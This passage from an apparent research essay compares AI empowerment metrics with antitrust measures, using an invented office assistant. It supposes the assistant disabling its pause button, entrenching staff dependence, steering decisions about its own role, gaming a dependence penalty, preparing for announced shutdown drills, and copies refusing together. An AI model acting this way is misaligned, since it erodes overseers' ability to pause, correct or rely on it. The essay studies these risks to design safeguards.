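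Heitzig and Potham's metric would record an improvement. Suppose each employee has 100 possible goals and can initially be sure of achieving 90 of them, which gives her 6.49 bits of power. With the assistant's help, she can be sure of achieving 95, or 6.57 bits. She would have only 5.32 bits if the assistant refused to help, but that doesn't affect the result because the metric uses the system's expected behavior. The 2025 version assumes the worst the system might do when predicting how cautiously people will plan, but calculates their power from the system's actual policy.

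It would help if the designer made the system assume that it may break down or start trying to reduce people's power, as both papers suggest. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the assistant will break down while an employee is pursuing a goal. She is still sure of the 40 goals she can achieve without it, and has a 99 percent chance at each of the other 55. The sum of the squares is 40 + 55 × 0.99² = 93.9, which is still better than 90. The metric would show a loss only if the chance of a breakdown were above about 4.7 percent. A permanent breakdown would count for more, because the full objective includes later periods, but the result would still depend on how likely the designer thought such a breakdown was.

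The metric might also lead the assistant to disable its own pause button. In a simplified version, a working button doubles an employee's options, because she can combine any goal with having the assistant paused or running. She has 190 options when it is running and 80 when it is paused, compared with 95 without a button. If the assistant tries to keep the average of 1 divided by her options low, it will disable the button only if she would keep it paused more than about 73 percent of the time. But if she could achieve only 5 goals without the assistant, and so had only 10 options when it was paused, it would disable the button if she would keep it paused more than about 6 percent of the time.

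Oberman's measure of human power would show the problem, because what the staff can guarantee has fallen from 90 percent to 40. It might have fallen further, since the assistant could delete records, which is worse than refusing. Oberman's measure of the adviser's power would also show the problem, because it covers everything the assistant could do to change events, including bringing the staff's work down from 90 percent to 40. The overall index of loss would miss it, showing a small gain (90 − 95 = −5) because the assistant gets credit for cooperating. Using these measures here stretches a theory about advice to cover a system that acts directly.

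Sharma and colleagues' method would probably detect nothing wrong. The staff have accurate beliefs and do what they want to do, and each conversation with the assistant might be an ordinary request for a payroll report.

### The antitrust measures compared

Each of the antitrust conceptions has a rough counterpart in the design of an AI system.

| Antitrust measure | AI counterpart | Effect in the office |
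| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer welfare | What people achieve with the system's help | Rises from 90% to 95% |
| Firm size | What the system itself can do | Hardly changes |
| Dependence | What people could achieve if it refused | Falls from 90% to 40% |
| Political influence | How far it shapes decisions about its own role | Not yet known |
| Structural control | Whether it sets the rules for other people's work | Not yet known |

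The first three rows resemble the case of the cheap platform with captive sellers, except that the assistant has no revenue for a size test to measure.

The last two rows depend on details that the invented case has left out so far. Suppose the office manager asks the assistant whether to hire a human administrator, and it advises her not to. If she follows the advice, the assistant's influence over her keeps the office dependent on it, much as a firm's political influence can protect its monopoly. A designer could count how often the manager follows the assistant's recommendations, but she might follow them because they are good. The designer would learn more by having someone else advise the manager on a sample of decisions about the assistant's role and seeing whether she decides differently.

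The assistant might also set the order in which it handles requests. If it swapped the sales department at the front of the queue with accounting at the back, the overall figure could stay at 95 percent. None of these metrics directly measures the assistant's power to make that swap. Calculating each person's guarantee separately would reveal part of that power, because each person's guarantee is lower if the assistant can put them last at any time.

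### Whether to combine the measures

A combined score could include harms that any single measure misses, but someone would again have to decide how much each measure counts. How serious that problem is depends on the alternatives. For example, the company might also be able to pay to keep one human administrator trained and the instructions up to date.

| Arrangement | If the assistant cooperates | If it refuses |
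| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 90% | 90% |
| Assistant as the only administrator | 95% | 40% |
| Assistant with a human backup | 94% | 85% |

A designer could score each arrangement by adding the first figure to some fraction of the second. The human backup scores best for any fraction between about 0.02 and 0.8, so people with very different priorities could agree on it. If the backup were impossible, they would have to choose between the first two rows. A designer using 0.05 would make the assistant the only administrator, while one using 0.2 would do without it. Combining the measures is fairly easy when a cheap safeguard exists, but otherwise it raises the same problem as the independent shops.

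The designer also has to measure dependence in a way that doesn't discourage good service. When the assistant is the only administrator, the staff achieve 95 percent of their goals with its help and 40 percent without it, a gap of 55 points. If the penalty were based on that gap, the assistant could shrink the gap to 30 points by helping the staff achieve only 70 percent of their goals. The valve maker could likewise pass a dependence test by making a worse valve. Penalizing the fall in what people can do without the assistant, from 90 percent to 40, would be better because worse help would not change that.

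Even this measure can mislead. The fallback might drop because a software supplier went out of business, which has nothing to do with the assistant. The 40 percent might apply only to the first day, and a contractor might restore most of the office's work within a week. Some lost abilities, such as navigating by the stars, matter little.

Separate limits would avoid some of these problems. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions that a designer could use its metric as a constraint, so that a system pursued some other task but could not let people's power fall in the long run. The assistant would satisfy this constraint under the ordinary metric, since the staff's power has risen. A limit on the fallback would work better. The company could require that the staff always be able to achieve 80 percent of their goals without the assistant, and otherwise let the assistant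 be as helpful as possible.

That seems better than putting all five measures into one score. The designer could keep a measure of the system's own abilities as an early warning, because checking what a system has access to is often easier than predicting what people would do without it. Influence and control over rules probably need human review for now, because rough numerical measures of them could penalize a system for giving good advice or keeping a sensible queue.

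### Where the comparison with antitrust breaks down

Antitrust law can compare a price with what it would be under competition, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI system's power over people. A company may pay a subscription for an AI office assistant, but that price reflects the developer's market power more than the assistant's power over the staff. To measure what the staff lose, the designer could compare the present with the office before the assistant arrived, the office if the assistant did nothing, or what a rival assistant could provide. These comparisons can give different answers, and there is no established market to show which is right.

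Courts also let a company justify its conduct. The valve maker, for example, might explain that it refused to supply a customer because the customer didn't pay. A penalty applies a formula, so its designer has to anticipate legitimate reasons for the conduct it penalizes. If the assistant refused to run the payroll because someone had broken into the system, a penalty on refusals would discourage what the company wanted. People can review the assistant's behavior later and change the formula, but by then the penalty may already have affected the assistant's training.

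Companies look for loopholes too, as they did when Congress raised the threshold for reporting mergers. But a firm usually needs lawyers and time to exploit one, and it may worry about its reputation or a future lawsuit. An AI system can try a great many behaviors during training, including ones nobody would have thought of, and training reinforces whichever score best. A measure that works fairly well in court could therefore fail badly as a training target. For the same reason, it may be safer to use some measures only to check a finished system.

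The most direct way to check how much staff depend on an AI assistant would be for the company to switch it off for a day and see what they can do without it. These drills would have to be unannounced, because an assistant that could predict them might prepare the staff for those days only. A court could hardly run the same test on a marketplace, closing it for a day to find out how much its sellers depended on it.

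A test that examines each copy of a system separately can miss people's dependence on the copies as a group. Suppose 20 copies of the assistant run the office together, and any of them can take over another's work. The staff would lose nothing if one copy refused, but they would be back at 40 percent if all 20 did. Similarly, no customer depended on any one mover in the movers' cartel, but the movers had to reach an agreement, and a court could look for evidence of it. Copies with the same training might all refuse in the same situation without communicating. The test therefore has to measure what people would lose if every copy stopped cooperating at once, and a backup assistant built on the same model shouldn't count as an alternative.
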